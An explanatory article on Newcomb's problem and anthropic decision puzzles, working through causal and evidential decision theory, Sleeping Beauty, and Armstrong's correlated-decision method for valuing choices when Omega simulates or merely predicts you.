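# Newcomb's problem with correlated decisions: can simulated and predicted copies be treated alike in expected-utility calculations?

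## What is Newcomb's problem, and what changes if Omega simulates you?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when you are unsure what your choice will bring. You are offered a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and you keep what is inside. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. You know all of this when you choose.

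The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick's paper, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks readers to imagine a being that has never, so far as they know, made a wrong prediction about them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which choice it is. Many later writers call the predictor Omega. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy whose 100 forecasts so far have all been correct. The story doesn't specify how Omega makes them.

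Your choice and Omega's forecast together allow four outcomes:

| | Omega expected one-boxing | Omega expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose you care only about the money, value each extra dollar as much as the last, and play once.

### Two ways to calculate

In each column of the table, two-boxing gets you $1,000 more than one-boxing. You get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is in the box, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. In decision theory, this means two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, because it is better in every state of the world.

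Reasoning by dominance can go badly wrong, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study for an exam because he thinks the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when your act doesn't influence which state you are in. Newcomb's problem seems to meet that condition, because Omega set the box's contents before you began to choose.

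Causal decision theory (CDT) builds the condition into the calculation. It is the rule that you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. An act's expected utility is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Let *q* be your probability that the million is in the opaque box. Your choice cannot change what Omega has already done, so a causal reasoner uses the same *q* for both acts:

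- one-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever *q* is, so there is no need to estimate it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on your performing it. An evidential reasoner asks how likely the million is *given* that you one-box, and how likely it is given that you two-box. Suppose Omega is right with probability *R*, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Then the expected payoffs are:

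- one-boxing: *R* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) calculates that if Omega is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever *R* is above 0.5005, so the two rules conflict even if Omega is only slightly better than a coin toss. Nozick thought that people would disagree only if Omega was almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60% everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this. By the formula above, an evidential reasoner would still one-box at 60%, expecting $600,000 rather than $401,000.

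The two rules differ because correlation is not the same as causation. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains this with a standard example in which a genetic lesion makes people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to cancer. An evidential reasoner compares the average well-being of people who smoke with that of people who don't. In Sjölander's notation, this reasoner maximises *E*(*U* | *A* = *a*), the expected utility among those who do *a*. A causal reasoner compares a population in which everyone is made to smoke with one in which everyone is made to abstain, and maximises *E*(*U*(*a*)), the expected utility if something set the act to *a*. Even if smoking were harmless, the lesion would make smokers look worse off in the first comparison, but it would affect both populations equally in the second.

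One-boxers point out that they are the ones who leave with the million. Causal theorists answer that this is an odd problem that rewards irrationality, and that any one-boxer could have had another $1,000 by taking the second box too. Sjölander notes that decades of argument have produced no consensus.

### Choosing a policy in advance

You can also ask what you would have wanted to commit to before the problem started. This means evaluating a policy, a rule for what to do in the problem, whereas CDT and EDT as stated above evaluate a single act. The *ex ante expected utility* of a policy is its expected payoff, calculated before the problem starts and assuming that every decision correlated with yours, including Omega's forecast, follows from that same policy.

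With an infallible Omega, the policy of one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and the policy of two-boxing is worth $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, also consider an Omega that is right 75% of the time, which makes the policies worth $750,000 and $251,000. Aaronson considers a random policy, in which you one-box with probability *p* and Omega, knowing *p* but not which choice you will make, fills the box with probability *p*. Your expected payoff is then $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is largest when you always one-box (*p* = 1).

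A causal theorist can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before you meet Omega, and still rational to take both boxes once you face them. How far CDT supports planning to one-box depends on when you plan and how Omega makes its forecast. If Omega bases its forecast on your DNA at birth, no later plan can influence it, and Cooper and colleagues observe that CDT then favours two-boxing even from the planner's point of view. Their own measure of the ex ante best policy includes any variation in the forecast that goes with your policy, whether or not your policy causes it.

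### Two ways Omega could work

Omega might predict much as an actuary does. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and records what people in each category have done. It forecasts, roughly, that you will do whatever most people in your category did. In one of Neal's examples, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The predictor may be looking at church membership lists or everyone's bowling scores, and somehow it is right 80% of the time.

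This is a real Newcomb problem only if you don't know everything about the setup. If a philosophy student knows that Omega asked only about her degree and that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides anything, so her own choice gives her no further evidence about it. But if you don't know how people in your category tend to choose, your choice is evidence about that, and therefore about what Omega put in the box.

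When Omega predicts your choice from records, however good they are, you are the only one who deliberates about the boxes. This is *prediction without simulation*.

Alternatively, Omega might run a copy of you. In Neal's version, you wait in an examination room while Omega measures your brain in great detail. A computer then simulates your coming deliberation, faster than you could carry it out, in a simulated room with simulated boxes. Omega fills the real box according to the simulated participant's decision, and then you go in. The detail matters because some people's choices depend on small events, such as whether a memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal thinks that an accuracy of something like 99.99% would require such a simulation. No existing technology comes close to it, and he notes that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy.

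Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together, not on what the system is made of. On that view, the simulated participant is conscious, and its experience is just like yours. In this problem, then, a *simulation* is a process that deliberates as you do and cannot tell that it is not you. A test would not help you find out whether you are the simulation. Aaronson imagines someone pinching themselves to prove they are real, and replies that the simulated version does exactly the same.

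When Omega simulates you, two deliberators face what looks like the same choice, but their decisions have different effects. The simulated participant's decision determines whether Omega puts the million in the box, and the physical participant's decision determines whether they take the $1,000 as well as whatever is in that box. The dominance argument assumes that Omega filled the box before you began to choose, which is false for the simulated participant. Philosophers disagree about whether you should take seriously the possibility that you are the simulation, and about what a causal reasoner should do if so. When Omega predicts from records instead, the assumption holds, and you can be sure that you are the person at the boxes.

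### Not knowing which one you are

This uncertainty differs from ordinary ignorance about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates it with a story by David Lewis. Two gods live in the same world, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest. Each knows every fact about what their world is like, but not which god he is. Similarly, you could know everything about Omega's equipment and procedure and still not know whether you are the person or the simulation.

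If Omega always runs exactly one simulation, it is natural to give each possibility a probability of 1/2. Assigning probabilities is harder when the number of deliberators depends on chance. For such cases philosophers use the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) introduced to a wide philosophical audience. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what probability should she give to the coin having landed heads?

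One answer is 1/2, because Beauty knew beforehand that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so she seems to learn nothing new when she wakes. The other answer is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Elga argues in two steps that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. First, if she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no more reason to think it was Monday than Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday are equally probable. Second, the researchers wake her on Monday either way, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. If she learned that it was Monday, she should then give heads 1/2, because the coin is fair and has not been tossed. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Monday, so all three possibilities have a probability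 of 1/3.

*Halfing* gives heads a probability of 1/2. It keeps the original probability of each possible world and divides it among the positions inside that world. *Thirding*, also known as the self-indication assumption, gives heads a probability of 1/3. It weights each position by the expected number of decision makers in it, then scales the weights to add up to one.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
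|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

As the top row shows, a halfer of this kind has to accept that learning it is Monday rules out the last column and raises Beauty's probability for heads to 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Elga rejects this in his second step.

Both methods still have defenders. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) supports halfing and uses Bayes' theorem to set out Lewis's reasoning that waking leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, because Beauty is certain to wake however the coin lands. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports thirding and introduces an outsider, Prince Probability, who may or may not find Beauty awake. Finding her awake gives him new information, so he lowers his probability for heads from 1/2 to 1/3. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes that others think the question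 has no determinate answer.

Cooper and colleagues show how the same puzzle can arise inside Newcomb's problem. In one such case, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs no simulation and decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates you once and fills the box if the simulated participant one-boxes. This Omega is always right on tails and right half the time on heads, so it is right 75% of the time overall. There is one deliberator if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, just as Beauty wakes once or twice. If you find yourself facing the boxes, a halfer will put the probability that you are the simulation at 1/4, and a thirder at 1/3.

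The probability that you are the person at the boxes therefore depends on Omega's method. It is 1 if Omega works from records and 1/2 if Omega always runs a single simulation. If Omega tosses a coin to choose between these methods, it is 3/4 or 2/3, depending on how you reason about your own position. This raises the question of whether you need to know Omega's method to calculate the expected utility of your choice. In *Correlated decision making* (2009), the mathematician Stuart Armstrong claimed that simulations and predictions can nevertheless be treated alike.

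## How does the method of correlated decisions value a choice?

Armstrong built his method to solve a puzzle about copies, and then applied it to Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky posted the puzzle on LessWrong, an online forum, on 8 September 2009, and Armstrong's two posts on the method followed on 23 and 26 September, according to GreaterWrong (2009), a site that mirrors the forum. Both the puzzle and Newcomb's problem involve *correlated decisions*, which are decisions at different places or times that come out the same, or tend to, because they share a source. When such decisions jointly produce a payoff, it is easy to count the payoff more than once.

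### The green and red rooms

Suppose that an experimenter will make 20 copies of you while you sleep, and that each copy will wake in a room of its own. A coin determines the colours of the rooms. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. (Yudkowsky's "coin" is a binary digit of pi that you have never looked up, but the arithmetic is the same.)

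The experimenter then offers a deal to the copies in green rooms. If they all say yes, every copy in a green room gets $1 and every copy in a red room loses $3. You care about all the copies equally, so you want the total to be as high as possible. If the deal goes ahead, the totals are:

- heads: 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = +$12
- tails: 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52

Before the experiment, heads and tails are equally likely, so a policy of accepting is worth 1/2 × $12 − 1/2 × $52 = −$20. Refusing is worth $0, so you hope your copies will refuse.

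Now you wake up in a green room. On heads, 18 of the 20 copies wake up in green rooms, and on tails only 2 do. Your evidence is therefore nine times as likely on heads, which raises your probability for heads from 50% to 90%. The deal now seems to be worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60, so you want to accept it. But you knew in advance that anyone who got to answer would be in a green room and would reason this way.

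In 1,000 runs of the experiment, with 500 heads and 500 tails, copies that always accept gain $6,000 on heads and lose $26,000 on tails, an average loss of $20 per run. Of the 10,000 wakings in green rooms, 9,000 follow heads, so the 90% is an accurate frequency. But if you write down the group's total result for each of those wakings, you count each $12 gain eighteen times and each $52 loss only twice. The average of these entries is +$5.60, although the copies have lost $20,000.

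This conflict arises under both halfing and thirding. There are 20 copies however the coin lands, so both methods start by giving each of the 40 possible positions a probability of 1/40. Eliminating the red rooms leaves 18 positions on heads and 2 on tails, so the probability of heads is again 90%. To keep it at 50%, you need a stricter rule that eliminates only worlds where nobody has your evidence. Somebody wakes in a green room either way, so this rule eliminates nothing, and the deal still looks like a loss of $20.

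Yudkowsky was tempted by something like that rule. He argued that an agent who revises its probabilities on this kind of evidence will want its future copies not to do so. But he worried that if you may never draw conclusions from your own position, you have no good answer to the suggestion that you are a brain that formed by chance out of random matter, with false memories.

### Does the puzzle need altruism, or copies?

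Yudkowsky first suspected that the trouble came from caring about a varying number of friends in green rooms, so he restated the puzzle for an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips. If all the copies in green rooms say yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Beforehand, the deal is worth 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 3 = −1 paperclip. To a copy in a green room, it seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips. The two values still conflict, even though the agent doesn't care about anyone's welfare.

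The copies' preferences still matter. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, distinguishes agents who serve a single impersonal cause, agents who care about everyone's welfare and agents who care only about themselves. Selfish agents can state their preferences in identical words ("everything to me!") and still want different things, just as nationalists in different countries can each say "my country, right or wrong". A selfish copy in a green room would accept the deal because it is certain to gain $1 while others bear the losses, which is an ordinary conflict of interest. In Yudkowsky's puzzle, however, all the copies want the same result both before and after they wake, so a change in preferences can't explain why they change their minds.

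A commenter who writes as Psy-Kosh then proposed a version without copies. Twenty people, who can trust one another to keep to a plan, first discuss what to do. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, and another holds 2 green and 18 red. A coin flip determines which bucket the organiser brings out. Each person draws and keeps one marble without seeing anyone else's. The organiser then offers the people with green marbles the same deal as in the version with copies.

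All the numbers carry over. The group should plan to refuse, because accepting costs it $20 on average, but anyone holding a green marble will think that accepting gains $5.60. The 90% probability that most of the marbles are green is hard to dispute here, because drawing a green marble from an unknown bucket is ordinary evidence for it. A ban on reasoning from your own existence therefore seems like the wrong remedy. Psy-Kosh thought that you should believe the 90% but, because of the way the payoffs work, choose as if you had never revised your probability.

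A later variant has the same structure, but a charity is the only beneficiary. Ten people go to separate rooms, and a coin toss makes one of them a "decider" on heads or nine of them "deciders" on tails. If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing. Beforehand, "yea" is worth an expected $550 and "nay" $700. But if the organiser tells you that you are a decider, tails becomes 90% likely, and "yea" seems to be worth an expected 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

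### Dividing the responsibility

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take responsibility for only part of the result. If the coin landed heads, you are one of 18 copies whose agreement brought about the deal, so you are responsible for 1/18 of what it does. If it landed tails, you are responsible for half. Yudkowsky's first reaction was distaste, but the sums come out as Bostrom hoped. In the paperclip version, a copy in a green room now calculates 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips, and refuses. In the version with money:

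0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = $0.60 − $2.60 = −$2

The result has the right sign because the two adjustments cancel. Let *n* be the number of copies in green rooms, which is 18 on heads and 2 on tails, or 10 on average. When you wake in a green room, you multiply each outcome's original probability by *n*/10, so the probability of heads becomes 1/2 × 18/10 = 0.9. When you count only your share of the payoff, you divide it by *n*. Each outcome therefore contributes its original probability times its original payoff, divided by 10. The −$2 is the original −$20 divided by the average number of green-room deciders, and this division never changes which choice is favoured.

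The same method also gives the right answer in the charity variant. A decider who counts only a share of the donation values "yea" at 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "nay" at 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. There are five deciders on average, and multiplying these values by five gives $550 and $700 again.

You can also get the right answer without considering responsibility. Suppose that, in the marble game, the organiser picks one of the people with green marbles at random and acts on that person's answer alone. This doesn't affect what happens if they would all answer alike, but it lets you work out how likely heads is *given that your answer counts*. Your green marble favours heads by 9 to 1. The chance that the organiser then picks you is 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails, which favours tails by 9 to 1. The two cancel, so when your answer counts, heads has a probability of 1/2 and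 accepting loses $20 on average.

### The correlated decision principle

Armstrong's first post turned Bostrom's suggestion into a general rule, the *correlated decision principle*. Under this principle, if you belong to a group of *N* individuals whose decisions are perfectly correlated, you should reason as if you had a 1/*N* chance of being the group's dictator, whose decision applies to everyone, and otherwise had no influence.

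His argument for the principle uses a device he called a "dictator filter". *N* people each make a decision in secret. Someone opens one decision at random, throws the rest away and alters everyone's memory, so that each person believes they made the opened decision. You have a 1/*N* chance of being the dictator, the person whose decision is opened, so the principle clearly applies. If the filter is added to a group whose members all decide alike, it makes no difference which decision is opened, and no memory needs altering. Armstrong concluded that people in a perfectly correlated group should reason as they would with the filter in place.

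In the green rooms, he combined the principle with thirding, which gives the 90%. He got an expected gain of −$2 per individual and −$20 for the group.

One commenter objected to Armstrong's first step, arguing that if everyone in the group is bound to choose as you do, you choose for all of them, so your chance of being the dictator is 100%. The commenter also pointed out that after the filter, everyone remembers having chosen what the group did, even if their original decisions were uncorrelated. Did the argument then imply that people with uncorrelated decisions should reason as a perfectly correlated group would? Armstrong replied that they should not, because they know *ahead of time* that their own vote has only one chance in *N* of deciding the outcome. He added that the alteration of memories could be dropped from the story.

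That deals with the uncorrelated voters, but not with the point about control. If 18 copies all reason alike and you say yes, whichever answer the experimenter opens will be a yes, so the group is certain to accept. The 1/18 is the probability that the experimenter opens *your* answer, not a measure of how far the outcome depends on reasoning like yours. The filter avoids counting one group decision 18 times, but it is no reason to think that each member has only an eighteenth of the control.

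Armstrong's figure of −$2 makes sense on this reading. If you are in a green room, the probability that the experimenter opens your answer is 0.9 × 1/18 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 10%. When that happens, accepting is worth −$20 on average, so its expected value is 10% of −$20, or −$2.

Another commenter later gave an explanation that applies to both sides of this exchange. You can hold everyone else's choice fixed and ask whether one person would want to change theirs, or you can let one person choose for everybody. Problems arise when several people decide and each calculates as though they alone were responsible for the whole result.

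### Must the probabilities and the shares go together?

You can revise your probability for heads or leave it at 50%, and you can count the whole payoff or only your share of it. For a copy in a green room, the four combinations value the deal as follows:

| | Counting the whole payoff | Counting only your share |
|---|---|---|
| Heads at 50% | −$20.00 | −$12.67 |
| Heads at 90% | +$5.60 | −$2.00 |

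Three of the four calculations favour refusing, but only two do so reliably. If accepting were worth +$100 to the group on heads instead of +$12, and still −$52 on tails, its expected value beforehand would be +$24. Someone who revises the probability and takes a share calculates +$2.40, and also accepts. Someone who takes a share but leaves the probability at 50% calculates about −$10.22 and refuses a good deal. Sharing the payoff corrects for revising the probability, so it introduces an error when the probability hasn't been revised.

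So you can't tell what probability people assign to heads from their choices alone. Armstrong makes this point about Sleeping Beauty, whose copies or later selves will decide as she does. Under causal decision theory, she should ignore those other decisions because she doesn't cause them, while under evidential decision theory, she should take them into account. A halfer who uses evidential decision theory will generally act like a thirder who uses causal decision theory. Beauty's choices also depend on how much responsibility she takes for a joint decision. By the time of this paper, Armstrong had stopped trying to find the right probabilities for such cases and relied instead on principles about decisions. The first is that an agent can commit itself to a later choice, unless its later self will forget the commitment or have different preferences. In the green rooms, an agent that can commit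 itself will commit to refusing.

All of this assumes that −$20 is the right answer and +$5.60 a mistake. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) disputes that. It defends both raising the probability of heads and counting everything that the correlated copies will do. If your evidence makes one world more likely, and many others in that world will choose as you do, these are separate facts, and the paper finds no principled objection to acting on both.

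The usual objection to this combination is that it lets others take your money. The essay discusses a pair of bets from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. On Sunday, before Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep, she accepts a bet that wins slightly more than $15 if the coin lands heads and loses slightly less than $15 if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, the experimenters offer her another bet, which loses slightly less than $20 on heads and wins slightly more than $5 on tails. An evidential reasoner who is a thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win the second bet twice if the coin lands tails. Her expected gain is therefore slightly more than 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = $0, and she accepts. But if she takes every bet, she loses about $5 however the coin lands.

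The author's answer depends on when Beauty gets to choose. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the later bets, because she can see that the full set loses money. If she can't, she has only the later bet to consider once she is awake. She thinks tails is likely enough to make that bet worth taking, and the author doesn't see why she should go on choosing as if it were still Sunday. The author adds that the charge applies only to people who follow evidential decision theory and care about their copies, and thinks it would be odd to adjust your beliefs about a coin to suit your ethics or your theory of choice.

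In the green rooms, this defence allows a copy to accept the deal if it never had the chance to commit itself. Groups of such copies then lose $20 per run on average. The defence makes less difference in Psy-Kosh's version, where the players meet beforehand and can bind themselves to refuse. Armstrong's method is for people who want their choice in the room to match the plan they would have made outside it.

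### Share, weight and add

In the first version of the method, Armstrong couldn't say why his principle gave a figure per individual in the green rooms but a total in the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, who may face the same choice at two junctions without knowing which one he has reached. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, pointed out that even the number *N* is unclear when some of the individuals may never exist. He asked whether anyone could apply the principle mechanically.

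*Correlated decision making*, the second post, answers with a procedure in three steps. It drops the dictators and keeps the shares. A *decision maker* is now any point at which one of the correlated decisions is made, and the steps are:

1. Work out each decision maker's *credit share*. If a payoff requires *N* correlated decisions, each decision maker gets 1/*N* of it.
2. Find each decision maker's *existence probability*, the probability that this decision maker comes to exist and decides.
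3. Multiply each share by the matching probability, and add up the results.

If decision maker *i* has the existence probability *e<sub>i</sub>* and the credit share *c<sub>i</sub>*, the value of the choice is the sum of *e<sub>i</sub>* × *c<sub>i</sub>* over all the decision makers. You calculate this for each option and pick the one with the highest total. Armstrong explained that you should ask how much you will gain in a world where you decide a certain way, rather than how much your own decision will bring in. He thereby conceded much of what the objector had said about control, since all the correlated decisions go the same way in such a world. The shares then divide a joint result into parts that add up to the whole.

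Armstrong later defended the equal split by comparing it to a vote. Suppose a policy would benefit ten people but passes only if all ten vote for it. Each could say that their vote made all the difference, or a tenth of it. If each vote instead brought about a tenth of the policy, it is hard to see what would change, as long as everyone voted the same way.

For the green rooms, the procedure gives:

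| | Possible decision makers | Existence probability of each | Credit share of each | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 | 1/2 | $12/18 (about $0.67) | +$6 |
| Tails | 2 | 1/2 | −$52/2 (−$26) | −$26 |

The total is −$20, the same as the value of the policy before the experiment. The 20 decision makers in this table are the 18 copies who will answer if the coin lands heads and the 2 who will answer if it lands tails, not the 20 copies in any one run. Copies in red rooms aren't in the table because nobody asks them anything, but their losses count towards the payoffs.

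The existence probabilities add up to 10 because they give the expected number of decisions, not the probabilities of where you might be. Dividing them by 10 gives the thirder's probabilities for a copy in a green room, which are 9/10 for heads and 1/10 for tails. Using these scaled probabilities with the same shares gives the earlier figure of −$2. This is why Armstrong describes the second step as an implicit use of thirding, even though you never have to ask how likely you are to be any particular copy.

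In the charity variant, the deciders choose between "yea" and "nay". There are nine possible deciders on tails and one on heads, each with an existence probability of 1/2. For "yea", each decider's share is $1,000/9 on tails and $100 on heads. Multiplying each share by its decider's existence probability and adding the results gives $500 + $50 = $550. For "nay", the shares are $700/9 and $700, and the same calculation gives $350 + $350 = $700. The deciders should therefore say "nay", as they would have agreed to do beforehand.

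In each of these sums, the size of a group cancels out, so 18 copies, each with an eighteenth of the payoff, together contribute as much as a single copy with all of it. Wei Dai objected that any other split adding up to the whole would give the same total. But the equal split allows Armstrong to treat Newcomb's problem in the same way, with your choice and Omega's forecast as the two correlated decisions.

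## Why does it make no difference to the sum whether Omega simulates or only predicts?

Suppose first that Omega is never wrong. There are two decision makers. One is the person at the boxes, and the other is Omega, deciding whether to fill the opaque box. If Omega runs a simulation, the simulated participant's decision takes the place of Omega's. Let *X* be the prize that may be in the opaque box, normally $1,000,000. The three steps then go as follows:

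1. If the correlated decision is to one-box, the payoff is *X*, and each decision maker gets a credit share of *X*/2. If it is to two-box, the opaque box is empty and the payoff is $1,000, so each gets $500.
2. Omega always makes a forecast and you always get to choose, so both decision makers have an existence probability of 1.
3. One-boxing is worth *X*/2 + *X*/2 = *X*, and two-boxing is worth $500 + $500 = $1,000.

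Omega's method affects who you might be, but none of the numbers in these steps:

| | Omega simulates you | Omega predicts without simulating |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that you are the box-chooser | 1/2 | 1 |
| Probability that you are the other decision maker | 1/2 | 0 |
| Existence probability of the box-chooser | 1 | 1 |
| Existence probability of the other decision maker | 1 | 1 |
| Total for one-boxing | *X* | *X* |
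| Total for two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The top two rows differ, but the calculation doesn't use them. This is the only argument *Correlated decision making* gives for treating simulations and predictions alike.

The argument stretches the method slightly. If Omega simulates you, the existence probabilities still scale to the thirder's probabilities for where you are, as they did in the green rooms, so 1 and 1 become 1/2 and 1/2. If Omega works from records, the existence probabilities are again 1 and 1, but you cannot be the forecast, so the second step is no longer a form of thirding. It counts the places where something settles the decision, even if you could not be there. Whether a bare forecast belongs in that count is a separate dispute.

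### Who gets credit for the visible $1,000?

It seems odd to credit Omega with $500 of the visible $1,000, because that money is in the transparent box whatever Omega forecasts, and only the person at the boxes can take it. Whether that person gets the million, however, depends only on the forecast, because they take the opaque box whichever option they choose.

You could therefore split the payoffs by cause. If you one-box, all of *X* would be credited to the forecast and none to the box-chooser. If you two-box, all of the $1,000 would be credited to the box-chooser. The totals are still *X* and $1,000, because both decision makers are certain to exist. The equal split is thus a convention, which was Wei Dai's objection to it.

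His examples were two rival rules, one giving all the responsibility to the first decision maker in the decision tree and the other giving it all to the last. Armstrong replied that he had noticed this and had picked the simplest rule. He described ten people whose decisions always match. In three different arrangements, each person's decision gives £10 to everyone in the group, £100 to that person, or £100 to the next person along. Your own decision brings you £10, £100 or nothing respectively, but if everyone acts, you get £100 in every case.

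### Weighting by who you might be

You might prefer to weight each share by the probability that you are that decision maker. If Omega simulates you, both probabilities are 1/2:

- one-boxing: 1/2 × *X*/2 + 1/2 × *X*/2 = *X*/2
- two-boxing: 1/2 × $500 + 1/2 × $500 = $500

This halves both totals, so the same choice still has the higher one. It also addresses another of Wei Dai's objections, that a calculation is not an expected utility if its probabilities don't add up to 1. In Newcomb's problem, they add up to 2. Armstrong answered that his total is a sum of expected utilities, one for each decision maker. Halving it gives the average per decision maker.

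Neal gets a matching figure with a different calculation. For a causal reasoner with a 1/2 chance of being the simulated participant, he calculates that one-boxing is worth 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. He notes that this is the gain per decision maker and that there are two of you, so if both one-box, the total gain is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

The halved totals above also differ by $499,500 ($500,000 − $500). The two figures match because the payoff in Newcomb's problem is one amount that depends only on the forecast plus another that depends only on the box-chooser's decision. Changing both decisions therefore changes the payoff by exactly the sum of what each change would do alone. Neal measures the effect of one decision with the other held fixed, whereas Armstrong divides up a joint result. In a problem where the decisions interact, the two figures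 can differ.

If Omega only predicts, you are certainly the box-chooser, so the weights are 1 and 0. You then count nothing but the box-chooser's share, and the split is no longer a harmless convention. With *X* at $1,000,000, the possibilities are:

| Weights for the box-chooser and the other decision maker | Equal split: one-boxing, two-boxing | Split by cause: one-boxing, two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
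| Existence probabilities, for either kind of Omega (1 and 1) | $1,000,000, $1,000 | $1,000,000, $1,000 |
| Who you might be, if Omega simulates (1/2 and 1/2) | $500,000, $500 | $500,000, $500 |
| Who you might be, if Omega only predicts (1 and 0) | $500,000, $500 | $0, $1,000 |

Two-boxing wins only in the bottom right-hand cell, which contains the causal theorist's reasoning. So Armstrong's result depends both on the two decisions matching and on adding up every decision maker's contribution, including those of decision makers you know you are not.

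### An Omega that makes mistakes

If Omega is sometimes wrong, the two decisions are only partly correlated. Armstrong handles this by splitting the problem into pieces in which the correlation is perfect. With probability *p*, Omega's forecast always matches your choice. With probability 1 − *p*, it is always the opposite of your choice. The payoffs are:

| | Forecast matches (probability *p*) | Forecast is the opposite (probability 1 − *p*) |
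|---|---|---|
| You take one box | *X* | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,000 | *X* + $1,000 |

Averaging across each row gives the value of each choice:

- one-boxing: *pX*
- two-boxing: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × (*X* + $1,000) = $1,000 + (1 − *p*)*X*

These are the evidential reasoner's formulas, with *p* for Omega's accuracy. One-boxing is better when *pX* is greater than $1,000 + (1 − *p*)*X*, which rearranges to

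*p* > 1/2 + $500/*X*.

For a prize of $1,000,000, this is the same threshold as before, 0.5005. It rises as the prize shrinks, to 0.55 for a prize of $10,000 and 0.75 for a prize of $2,000. If the prize is only $1,000, one-boxing can't do better than two-boxing, even against a perfect Omega.

The pieces needn't correspond to anything Omega does, but they can. Neal mentions a case in which the simulation itself is highly accurate and a careless assistant makes random errors when filling the boxes. If the assistant does the opposite of what the simulation indicates one time in ten, then *p* is 0.9. You and the simulated participant still decide alike, and all the error comes in afterwards. (Errors inside the simulation, which make the simulated participant decide differently from you, raise further questions for a causal reasoner.)

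Other mixtures fit the same accuracy. One is the coin-toss model from Cooper and colleagues, in which Omega is right 75% of the time because it simulates you on tails and fills the box at random on heads. Armstrong's mixture for the same Omega has a matching forecast three-quarters of the time and an opposite one the rest of the time. The expected payoffs agree:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
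| Armstrong's mixture | 3/4 × $1,000,000 + 1/4 × $0 = $750,000 | 3/4 × $1,000 + 1/4 × $1,001,000 = $251,000 |
| Coin-toss mixture | 1/2 × $1,000,000 + 1/2 × $500,000 = $750,000 | 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $501,000 = $251,000 |

The two models differ in how many decision makers there are. In Armstrong's, both always exist. In the coin-toss model, the simulated participant exists only half the time, and the rest of the time the whole result is attributed to your choice. This difference doesn't change the totals, and neither does the choice between halfing and thirding.

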